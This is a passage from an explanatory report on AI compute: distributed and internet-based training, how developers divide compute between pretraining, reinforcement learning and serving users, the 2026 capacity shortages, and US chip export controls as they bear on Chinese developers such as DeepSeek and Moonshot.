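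The method may be as useful for coping with chip failures as for training across distant sites. If each of 1.2 million chips fails once a year, one fails every 26 seconds on average. In DeepMind's simulation of such a cluster, eight decoupled groups did useful work 88% of the time. Ordinary training did useful work 58% of the time when it could continue without the broken chips and 27% when it could not. Douillard compares the new method only with the lower figure, which makes the gain look larger. DeepMind also combined two generations of TPUs in one run without reducing the model's quality, so a developer could keep using older chips alongside new ones.

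No one has publicly shown any of this working near frontier scale. Training the 5-billion-parameter model took about 3e22 FLOP, or 1/30,000 of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. DeepMind reports that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, but the largest models it tested were small.

### Training over the public internet

Start-ups and volunteer networks use related methods to pool chips that belong to different people. Home connections are far too slow for ordinary data parallelism. Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 that way would take 5,000 years at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

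Covenant-72B was the largest such run by March 2026, according to its developers. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes a network that anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part overall. A scoring program tested whether each participant's update improved the model, and a cryptocurrency network rewarded useful contributions.

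Each participant trained for 30 inner steps, about 20 minutes, and then sent a heavily compressed update. The software divided the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each. It used 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position:

compression = (4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146x

Each participant stored what it had left out and added most of it to the next update. Exchanges took 70 seconds per round, so the chips were training about 94% of the time.

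The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. Llama 2 did better on several other tests, but Meta had trained it on nearly twice as much text. Lidin and colleagues also list two earlier internet-trained models, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience. The factor-of-six rule gives the compute for all three:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute is larger by |
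|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6e22 | 16,000x |
| Consilience (first run) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9e23 | 3,300x |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8e23 | 2,000x |

Epoch AI found that the compute used in these projects had grown about 20x a year since 2020, four times the rate for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts it will catch up this decade, mainly because the projects would struggle to attract enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, could have done only 2e25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak, about as much as GPT-4 needed. A network with as much invested as Bitcoin could reach 3e27, but its owners would need a similar financial incentive.

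The gap matters for regulation because many proposals for monitoring AI assume that frontier training happens in a few large data centres that governments can track.

### How far this removes the power limit

The power available at one site is no longer a firm limit on the size of a training run for a company with several large sites and fast fibre between them. Synchronous training does the same calculation wherever the chips are, so splitting it across sites doesn't make the model worse, and the network costs little compared with the chips. Reinforcement learning is even easier to split, because the sites that generate the model's attempts only need to send back text and occasionally collect new parameters. Prime Intellect, the start-up behind INTELLECT-1, has done this over the internet with more than 800 machines.

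The largest known run probably didn't need several sites. By the earlier estimate, GPT-6 Astra's training would have drawn about 115 MW for computing over 100 days, an eighth of what Colossus 2 draws. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single sites while they can get the power, and to split runs across sites mainly above 10 GW. Long links between sites add points of failure and require permits in several states, and a future training method might need faster communication than the links can provide.

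Spreading a run across sites also does not reduce the total power it needs. Smaller sites are easier to find, but Epoch reports that US grid connection requests above 200 MW take more than 55 months, and all 23 sites in its example are larger than that. The main advantage is that a developer can use spare capacity wherever it exists and avoid places where permits or grid connections are delayed. If turbines and transformers are scarce nationwide, the developer will have to compete for them whether it builds 23 sites or one.

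## Dividing compute between pretraining, reinforcement learning and users

In November 2024, several news outlets reported that larger pretraining runs were giving AI companies smaller gains than expected. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI and left to start a competitor, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Over the next year, developers improved their models without larger pretraining runs by putting more of their compute into reinforcement learning (RL) and into models that write out long reasoning before they answer. But generating that reasoning takes more compute for each answer, and by spring 2026 some companies were limiting how much paying users could use their models.

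### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and called it its largest model so far. Developers paid $150 per million output tokens, 15 times the price of GPT-4o. The model was slow, as any very large model was on eight-chip servers. At first only subscribers to the $200-a-month plan could use it in ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was because the company had run out of GPUs. In July OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service. By then it had released GPT-4.1, which it said did similar or better work at much lower cost.

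OpenAI's own test results suggest that the extra pretraining worked. The table compares GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model released a month earlier at $4.40 per million output tokens.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (recall of facts) | 38% | 63% | 15% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 54% | 71% | 80% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 9% | 37% | 87% |

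GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by a wide margin on all three tests, but a much cheaper model beat it at science and maths. Coding mattered more commercially. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and saw this as a disaster. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP of pretraining. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that it had used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to Transformer.

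OpenAI could hardly have kept to the pattern. It reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An H100 is about three times as fast, so a run 100 times larger would have needed about 800,000 H100s for the same period, more than OpenAI had in total at the start of 2025. Even a run of 1e27 FLOP would have occupied about half of its chips for three months, which You called "pretty irresponsible" for a company that also had to serve users and run experiments. According to You, a hundredfold increase every two years, or tenfold a year, is unrealistic, but a hundredfold increase every three years, or about fivefold a year, might be feasible.

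### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

OpenAI introduced the alternative in September 2024 with a preview of o1, a model trained by RL to reason at length before answering. OpenAI published few details of its method, but DeepSeek described its own when it released R1 in January 2025.

For each maths or programming problem, the model writes a group of attempts, typically 16. A program compares each final answer with the known solution, or runs the code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training software then measures how much better each attempt did than the rest of its group:

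advantage = (attempt's reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If four of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.7 and each failure gets −0.6. Training makes every token of the successful attempts more likely and every token of the failures less likely, without anyone having to write out an example solution.

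DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to the base version of V3 without first training it on examples of reasoning. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71%. The model also began to write much longer answers, because it succeeded more often when it checked its steps.

DeepSeek later reported that training R1, including this experiment, took about 147,000 GPU-hours, compared with 2.8 million for V3. Those extra GPU-hours, about 5% of V3's total, produced a larger gain in maths than OpenAI got from building GPT-4.5.

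The method has two limits. It needs tasks that a program can check, so it suits maths and code better than, for example, legal advice. The model must also succeed some of the time. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with better pretraining succeeds at harder problems, so it has more problems to learn from.

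RL needs eight FLOP per active parameter for each token of an attempt, a third more than pretraining, because the model has to generate the token before training on it. Generating tokens also leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, so RL takes more chip time than the operation count suggests.

### Longer reasoning in place of a larger model

OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 12% and o1 scored 74% on the same 2024 maths competition. When o1 answered each problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, it scored 83%. OpenAI's charts showed accuracy rising steadily each time OpenAI multiplied the compute used for either RL or longer reasoning.

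Longer reasoning costs money every time someone asks a question. At o1's launch price of $60 per million output tokens, an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning cost 60 cents, compared with half a cent for a 500-token answer from GPT-4o.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written several analyses of AI scaling, uses a rule of thumb from earlier research: 1,000 times as much inference improves a model about as much as 100 times the training compute. This gives a rough break-even point. Let *T* be the compute used to train a model and *S* the compute used to serve it over its lifetime. Training with 100 times the compute adds 99*T*, and the compute-optimal model is then ten times larger, which adds 9*S* to the serving bill. Reasoning 1,000 times as long adds 999*S*. The costs are equal when

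99*T* + 9*S* = 999*S*, or *S* = *T* ÷ 10

Long reasoning therefore saves compute overall only while serving takes less than a tenth as much compute as training. A popular model quickly reaches that point, which comes once users have generated about 30% as many tokens as it was trained on. A thousandfold increase is an extreme case, and the first few thousand tokens of reasoning are often well worth the compute. But the calculation explains why no company applies maximum reasoning to everything. Lennart Heim told Scientific American that ChatGPT's default setting decides for each question whether to use a model that reasons at length or one that answers at once.

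### How far RL scales

RL improved quickly in 2024 and 2025 partly because developers had used so little compute for it before. The table shows how a tenfold increase in RL compute affects total training compute.

| RL compute, as a share of pretraining | After a tenfold increase | Increase in total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 10% | 100% | 82% |
| 100% | 1,000% | 450% |

Developers used up the easy increases in RL compute within about a year. OpenAI said that o3, its next large reasoning model after o1, used ten times as much training compute. In July 2025 xAI presented Grok 4 as having used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Epoch researchers quoted in the publication Transformer thought that spending on RL could not keep growing at that rate for much more than another year.

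#### The ScaleRL study

The best public evidence on what further RL would achieve is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which Khatri, Madaan and colleagues at Meta and several universities published in October 2025. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training methods, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model solving maths problems, and combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL.

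Pretraining error falls along a curve with no obvious end in sight. Khatri and colleagues found that RL scores followed an S-shaped curve with a ceiling:

score = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ compute)^*B*)

The midpoint is the compute at which the model reaches half its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. If *B* is 1, ten times the midpoint compute gives 91% of the eventual gain and 100 times gives 99%, so another tenfold increase adds less than one percentage point.

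Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the model's performance over the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest reinforcement learning (RL) run, and performance over the next 50,000 followed it closely. Most changes to the method only affected how fast the model approached its performance ceiling, but a few changed the ceiling itself. Computing the model's last layer in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Starting from a bigger model helped even more. A sparse model with 17 billion active parameters passed the small model's best score with a sixth of the RL compute.

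Frontier developers use far more compute. Even if each GPU-hour counts as 2.5 H100-hours, the longest run used about a thousandth of the compute Epoch estimates for training Grok 4. The ceiling also applies to one model on one kind of problem. A developer that keeps adding harder tasks and new subjects may start a new curve each time, which this experiment didn't test.

#### Ord's objection and the replies

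Ord argues that RL uses compute inefficiently. In pretraining, a model gets a correction from every token. In RL, it may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit of information.

Ord also compared the slopes in OpenAI's charts for o1. A tenfold increase in RL compute raised accuracy about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, so it took 10,000 times as much RL to match the gain from reasoning 100 times as long. Combined with his rule of thumb for inference, this means RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining. Ord thinks the industry has already had one millionfold increase in RL compute, at little cost because it started from almost nothing. A second would multiply the total cost of training by about a million.

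The millionfold figure is uncertain because Ord read the slopes off OpenAI charts that didn't label the amounts of compute and covered only one model on one maths competition, then multiplied the result by another rough estimate. The argument that RL stops being a small addition to training compute once it uses as much as pretraining doesn't depend on that figure. It follows from the arithmetic in the table above.

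Ord also worries that models improved by RL need ever more inference. *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a gu-log blog post, summarises a reply from Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI, who agrees that RL leads to more inference but thinks Ord underestimates how fast its cost falls. If the cost fell tenfold each year, a task that takes $50,000 of inference today would take $5,000 next year and $500 the year after. This is a good answer for any fixed task, but it helps less at the frontier, where developers keep moving on to tasks that need longer reasoning.

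Ord's argument and the ScaleRL results both suggest that the way to get more out of RL is to start with a better pretrained model. In a post that Transformer quotes, Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, similarly wrote that pretraining was not dead and would matter again once the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

### Whether larger pretraining has returned

OpenAI now has enough chips for a training run that was impractical for GPT-5. A run of 1e27 FLOP over 90 days takes about 160,000 H100-equivalents at the speed and utilisation of the earlier worked example. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later, so the share needed for such a run fell from 42% to 9%.

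Developers have said little about whether they used the opportunity. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited better pretraining and post-training and wrote that there were "no walls in sight". He did not say that Google had used more compute, and better data or a better design could have produced the same result. Musk has been more specific, but neither the 6- nor the 10-trillion-parameter model he described had been released as Grok 5 by early December.

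The rest of the evidence is inferred by people outside the companies. Bojie Li's test of factual recall suggests that GPT-5.5 is four times as large as GPT-5.4, and models learn facts mostly in pretraining. Epoch estimates that GPT-6 Astra took 9.4e26 FLOP to train, including both pretraining and RL. If OpenAI used half of that for RL, pretraining took 4.7e26 FLOP, about the same as Epoch's estimate for all of Grok 3's training a year and a half earlier.

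Test scores have also risen faster than before. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's combined index of AI tests, higher than the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra predicted. Larger pretraining runs or better RL could explain this. Leading developers are probably pretraining larger models again, though no published figure confirms it. The main reasons are likely that they now have enough compute to do so and have used up the RL gains that needed the least compute.

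### Supply and demand for tokens

Reasoning models and agents have greatly increased the compute needed to serve users. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many tokens Nvidia's newest chips, the GB200 and GB300, could produce. It counted all those sold by the end of 2025, about 48,000 racks and 40% of the world's AI computing power, and assumed that every rack served the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 at a speed of at least 35 tokens per second per user.

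For each request, Epoch worked out how long a rack needs for the arithmetic and how long for moving data to and from memory, and took the longer time. It then lowered the result to match real test runs. Capacity depends heavily on how much text the model has to read before it writes 1,000 tokens:

| Input per request | Typical use | Output tokens per second, all racks |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | General questions | 20 billion |
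| 25,000 tokens | Coding agents | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | Long agent sessions | 500 million |

Demand is growing faster than this capacity (10x a year for the tokens processed worldwide, against 3.4x, as given earlier), but it starts from a much lower level. The research newsletter Exponential View puts the world total at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or 5 billion a second. If eight in nine of those are input, as in the table's first row, providers write about 560 million tokens a second, a thirty-sixth of the capacity. The ratio of demand to capacity grows 2.9x a year (10 ÷ 3.4), so demand would take more than three years to reach capacity.

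The 36x margin is too optimistic, because leading models cost more to run than Kimi. OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5 as Moonshot does for Kimi, and Epoch guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit while Moonshot sells at close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 would cost nearly four times as much per token to serve. If, in addition, half of the racks did research instead of serving users, the margin would shrink to about 5x, and growing demand would use it up in about a year and a half. On the other hand, many of today's tokens come from models much smaller than Kimi.

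Coding agents could cause a shortage sooner. There are about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day. Epoch calculated that if all daily users consumed as much as staff at Meta or the heaviest permitted users at Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The racks can supply only 500 million per second for long sessions.

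Epoch calls its estimates highly uncertain. Prices changed during the period, and the calculation assumes a fixed model size, although smaller models increasingly do work that used to need large ones.

#### Capacity for agents

Agents now matter most for this balance. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), of SemiAnalysis, write that agents working through many steps with long contexts dominated inference traffic by August 2026. In their benchmark, which imitates coding agents, more than 95% of the input repeats earlier text whose KV cache the server has already stored. The chips therefore do little new arithmetic for each step but have to store and read very large caches.

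Peak arithmetic speed is a poor measure of capacity for this kind of work, so Epoch built an index of how fast chips actually run inference. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li combined the index with chip sales and found that the world's capacity to serve agents grew 4.6x while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6x. Larger memories and faster links between chips probably explain much of the difference. Supply for agents is therefore growing faster than Epoch's May estimate implied, but still less than half as fast as the demand figures.

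The supply of compute will be very large in absolute terms. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory to estimate how many chips factories could produce through 2027. They calculate that two years' worth of these chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the best current models, or billions on cheaper ones. Price will limit how much compute any one user gets.

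### Rationing

Users noticed the shortage in spring 2026. In late March, heavy users of Claude complained that they had reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American. Anthropic told subscribers that sessions would use up their limits faster at peak hours. It stopped OpenClaw and some other outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. A few weeks earlier, the head of its coding product had said the company had lowered the model's default reasoning level.

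OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, while four million developers a week were using its coding assistant, Codex. A shortage of compute could explain the closure, though Sora may also have earned too little to keep.

Anthropic's growth explains most of its difficulty. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. New chips take months to reach a data centre even without shortages, so chips ordered in January could not have met that demand by March. Ordering far more in advance would have been risky. Heim points out that a company that overbuilds has spent huge sums on idle capacity, and that nobody can forecast how much it will need.

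Subscriptions make rationing more likely. A customer who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider about ten times as much but pays the same $20 a month. Companies could raise the price instead, and Heim expects them to eventually. In April, though, he thought they preferred limits that let everyone keep some access.

Peak-hour rules work because demand for inference rises and falls with the working day. Moving some of that demand to the night lets the same chips serve more people. RL can also use the off-peak hours, since generating the model's attempts at tasks is ordinary inference and can be delayed.

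More spending has not quickly removed the shortage. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' planned investment for the year at nearly $700 billion, but some of that pays for leases and power contracts that won't provide capacity until later.

### Research or customers

Published figures on how companies divide their compute mostly cover 2025. Epoch AI compiled the figures for Anthropic from press reports, and the figures for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from their share-offering documents. It inferred the figure for OpenAI from reported spending.

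| Developer | Period | Research and training | Inference | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | – | – | about 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Epoch estimated Anthropic's inference spending from The Information's report of $4.5 billion in revenue and a 40% gross margin, treating the remaining 60% of revenue as the cost of inference. Companies with more customers tend to use a smaller share of their compute for research. That share has also fallen at OpenAI, which used more than half of its compute for research in 2024.

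Spending has since grown so much that the 2025 shares may be out of date. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Anthropic reportedly spent about $3 billion in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second.

Buying capacity at short notice was expensive for Anthropic. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, a Chinese news report on the company's filing, compute and infrastructure took 58% of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48% in the second. The $9.9 billion total included $5 billion for short-term capacity, which cost much more than the same capacity under a multi-year contract. Revenue reached $17 billion, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company returned to an operating loss.

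Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research. The final training run's share may now be very small. At the rental prices used earlier, a run the size of GPT-6 Astra would cost about $700 million, or 3% of OpenAI's 2026 research budget if research still gets half of the company's compute. A developer short of compute can therefore often protect its main run by cutting experiments, but it risks finding fewer improvements for the next model.

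AI systems are starting to use part of the research budget. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that, in one week of July 2026, research and development done by AI used about 12% of its research compute and safety work about 6%. Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. Growth that fast can't last long, but for now OpenAI's researchers are competing with its customers for inference.

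## Developers with restricted access to chips

The US government has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, so Chinese developers have fewer options than American ones, who can usually pay more or wait when they run short. Chinese models are the closest thing to a natural experiment on how much a compute limit matters, but they are imperfect evidence. Some restricted chips still reach China, and Chinese companies also have less money and can learn from the American models they are trying to match.

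### What the controls allow

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules for chips. Its 2022 rules stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China, but they covered only chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia kept the H100's arithmetic speed, cut its link speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold the modified chip in China as the H800. BIS banned the H800 in October 2023. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had fast memory but only about 15% of the H100's 8-bit arithmetic speed, so it was useful for running models but poor for training them.

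The United States has since both tightened and loosened the policy. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips. These include the H200, which matches the H100's speed and has more memory. They do not include the newer Blackwell chips.

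A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Owning chips abroad, by contrast, required a licence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says this requirement has applied since November 2023 to any company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever the chips go. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in May that the requirement was still in force, although the agency had stopped enforcing parts of a broader 2025 rule.

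On 16 November 2026 BIS announced a rule aimed at chip rental. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the rule requires data centres and chip exporters to check who owns or controls their customers. Companies also need new licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and those with sales under way have 90 days to get them.

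Nvidia had already begun to limit rentals. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers at Nvidia's overseas cloud partners, and a black-market price of $2.8 million for a B300 rack. In early December, Chinese companies still had one legal route, which was to build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026).

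The main domestic supplier is Huawei. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, according to specifications Huawei announced in 2025. Huawei compensates by linking large numbers of chips into "supernodes". But it cannot easily make up for a shortage of chips. Its manufacturer, SMIC, has no access to the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses, and US controls also cover high-bandwidth memory.

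### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek trained V3 in late 2024 on 2,048 H800s, according to Tom's Hardware. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, training took an estimated 3.3e24 FLOP, about a twelfth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. V3 did better than Llama on most of the tests DeepSeek reported.

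The whole run, including the short later stages, took 2.79 million chip-hours. DeepSeek multiplied that by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour and got $5.6 million, which much of the press coverage treated as the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. The figure also assumes rented chips. Buying 2,048 chips and a building to house them would cost about $66 million at the Colossus 2 price of $32,000 per H100-equivalent.

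A fairer comparison applies the same accounting to Llama. Meta trained it for 72 days on 16,000 H100s, which comes to 28 million chip-hours, or $55 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek-V3 cost about a tenth as much, and sparsity explains nearly all of the saving, since V3 had one-eleventh as many active parameters.

The H800's slow links made a sparse model harder to train, because each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts. DeepSeek limited the router to picking a token's eight experts from at most four servers, so a token crossed the slow network no more than four times per layer. Faster links inside each server then passed it to the right chips. DeepSeek also reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data while the rest computed.

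Even so, the pretraining run achieved only about 17% of the chips' 8-bit peak, compared with 28% in Epoch's estimates for Grok 4. The slow links and the steps that DeepSeek kept in 16 bits probably both contributed.

### DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek and Moonshot have since trained larger models. The table covers only pretraining and applies the factor-of-six rule to the figures in the companies' technical reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Kimi K2* (2025).

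| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3e24 | 290x |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0e24 | 320x |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5e24 | 380x |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7e24 | 97x |
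| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion | unknown | perhaps 2–3e25 | 30–45x |

The range for K3 is a guess, because Moonshot AI's launch post gives no token count, total compute or training hardware. The lower end assumes that K3 was trained on as much text as V4-Pro, and the upper end assumes that Moonshot kept K2's ratio of tokens to active parameters.

It is also unclear which chips trained V4. Huawei said its chips did part of the training for Flash, the smaller version, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. Quartz (2026) reports that the split between Huawei and Nvidia chips is unknown. Tom's Hardware describes V4 as trained on Huawei chips, but Huawei's statement doesn't support that for the larger model. Huawei's newest chips could run V4 on the day of its release, as Chow and Chen reported, but running a finished model is much easier than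 training one.

At V3's efficiency, V4-Pro would have taken 7.9 million H800-hours to train, or about 160 days on the 2,048 chips used to train V3, so it did not need a huge cluster.

DeepSeek designed V4 to tolerate slow links. For each token sent to an expert, the chip does 6*hd* FLOP, where *h* is the width of the model's layers and *d* the width of the expert. The links carry 3*h* bytes: one per number on the way out and two on the way back. Dividing the arithmetic by the traffic gives

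6*hd* ÷ 3*h* = 2*d* = 6,144 FLOP per byte

for V4-Pro. A gigabyte per second of link speed is therefore enough for about 6 trillion FLOP per second. A chip with an H800's peak speed would need about 320 gigabytes per second, and anything faster would be wasted on this part of the work.

DeepSeek V4's software lets a chip compute and communicate at the same time. It splits the model's experts into small groups, so that the chip works on one group while the data for the next arrives. On Nvidia and Huawei chips, this made inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as doing the steps separately. DeepSeek could also drop V3's limit of four servers per token. A new attention design cut the KV cache for a million-token conversation to 10% of V3.2's, which saves memory that China has trouble buying.

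Moonshot took sparsity further with K3, which uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. The company estimates that its changes to design and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2. The launch post also mentions tests in which K3 optimised software for Nvidia's H200 and for another vendor's chip, so Moonshot has some access to H200s, but the tests don't show which chips it used to train K3.

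### Complaints about compute

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model had weaker world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and promised more pretraining.

The shortage also affects customers. When DeepSeek released V4, it said that Pro could cost up to 12 times as much as Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity". It expected the price to fall once Huawei delivered more supernodes. Pro has only 3.8 times as many active parameters as Flash, so the extra computation per token explains less than a third of the price difference. Moonshot paused new subscriptions after K3's launch because it lacked compute, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical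 Report*.

### How far behind they are

Most estimates of the gap are based on when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI used its own combined index of AI tests, and its *Data Insights* gives a separate figure for cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluator METR on how long a task models can complete.

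| Measure | Date | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own comparison on reasoning tests | April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3–6 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January–May 2026 | Best available | 4 months |
| METR task length, fitted by Mozilla | September 2026 | Best available | 4.4 months |
| Epoch's cybersecurity index | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, from Z.ai | 6–7 months |
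| Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Raschka's figure grows every day until someone releases a better open model. It was 64 days when K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, compared with 95 days for K3 at its release. All these figures are based on publicly available closed models, and Raschka points out that their developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

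Models can also lag further behind on particular skills than they do on average, as the cybersecurity figure suggests. K3 scored 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, the science test, against 92.6% for Claude Fable 5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of specialist knowledge, K3 scored 43.5% against Claude Fable 5's 53.3%. V4-Pro is similarly close to the leading models in reasoning but further behind in recalling facts. One would expect this pattern from developers short of pretraining compute.

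Export controls are not the only cause of these lags. Amazon can buy any chip it wants, yet its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, almost twice as far as Kimi. The effort a company puts into its open models evidently matters too.

### Explaining the small gap

Measured in compute, V4-Pro is far more than six months behind the frontier. Its pretraining used about half the compute that Epoch estimates for GPT-4, which came out three years earlier, and a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. If compute alone determined capability and frontier training compute grew 5x a year, a model three to six months behind would have used only 1.5 to 2.2 times less compute than the frontier.

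Better algorithms explain why V4-Pro is so much better than GPT-4, but they less easily explain why it is close to its American contemporaries, which also benefit from better algorithms. Moonshot's claimed gain of 2.5x in the year between K2 and K3 is also within the usual range, in the middle of 2x to 3x. Chinese developers might still be more efficient than American ones, but no one can check without compute figures for the closed models.

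#### Chips obtained despite the controls

Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is more capacity than Anthropic reportedly had at the end of 2025, though many Chinese companies would be sharing it.

Public evidence about these developers comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. Servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far more than ordinary servers. SemiAnalysis estimates the visible trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

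The direction of this evidence is convincing, but the 1.5 GW figure depends on private data that SemiAnalysis sells. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, and some of the expensive ones could contain licensed H200s. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek has faced several investigations into whether it bought restricted chips through Singapore.

The number of parameters and training tokens in DeepSeek's V4-Pro determines how much compute pretraining took, wherever the chips came from, so smuggled chips can't explain the model's efficiency. Extra chips would matter for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving users, but DeepSeek has not said how much compute it uses for these.

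#### Distillation

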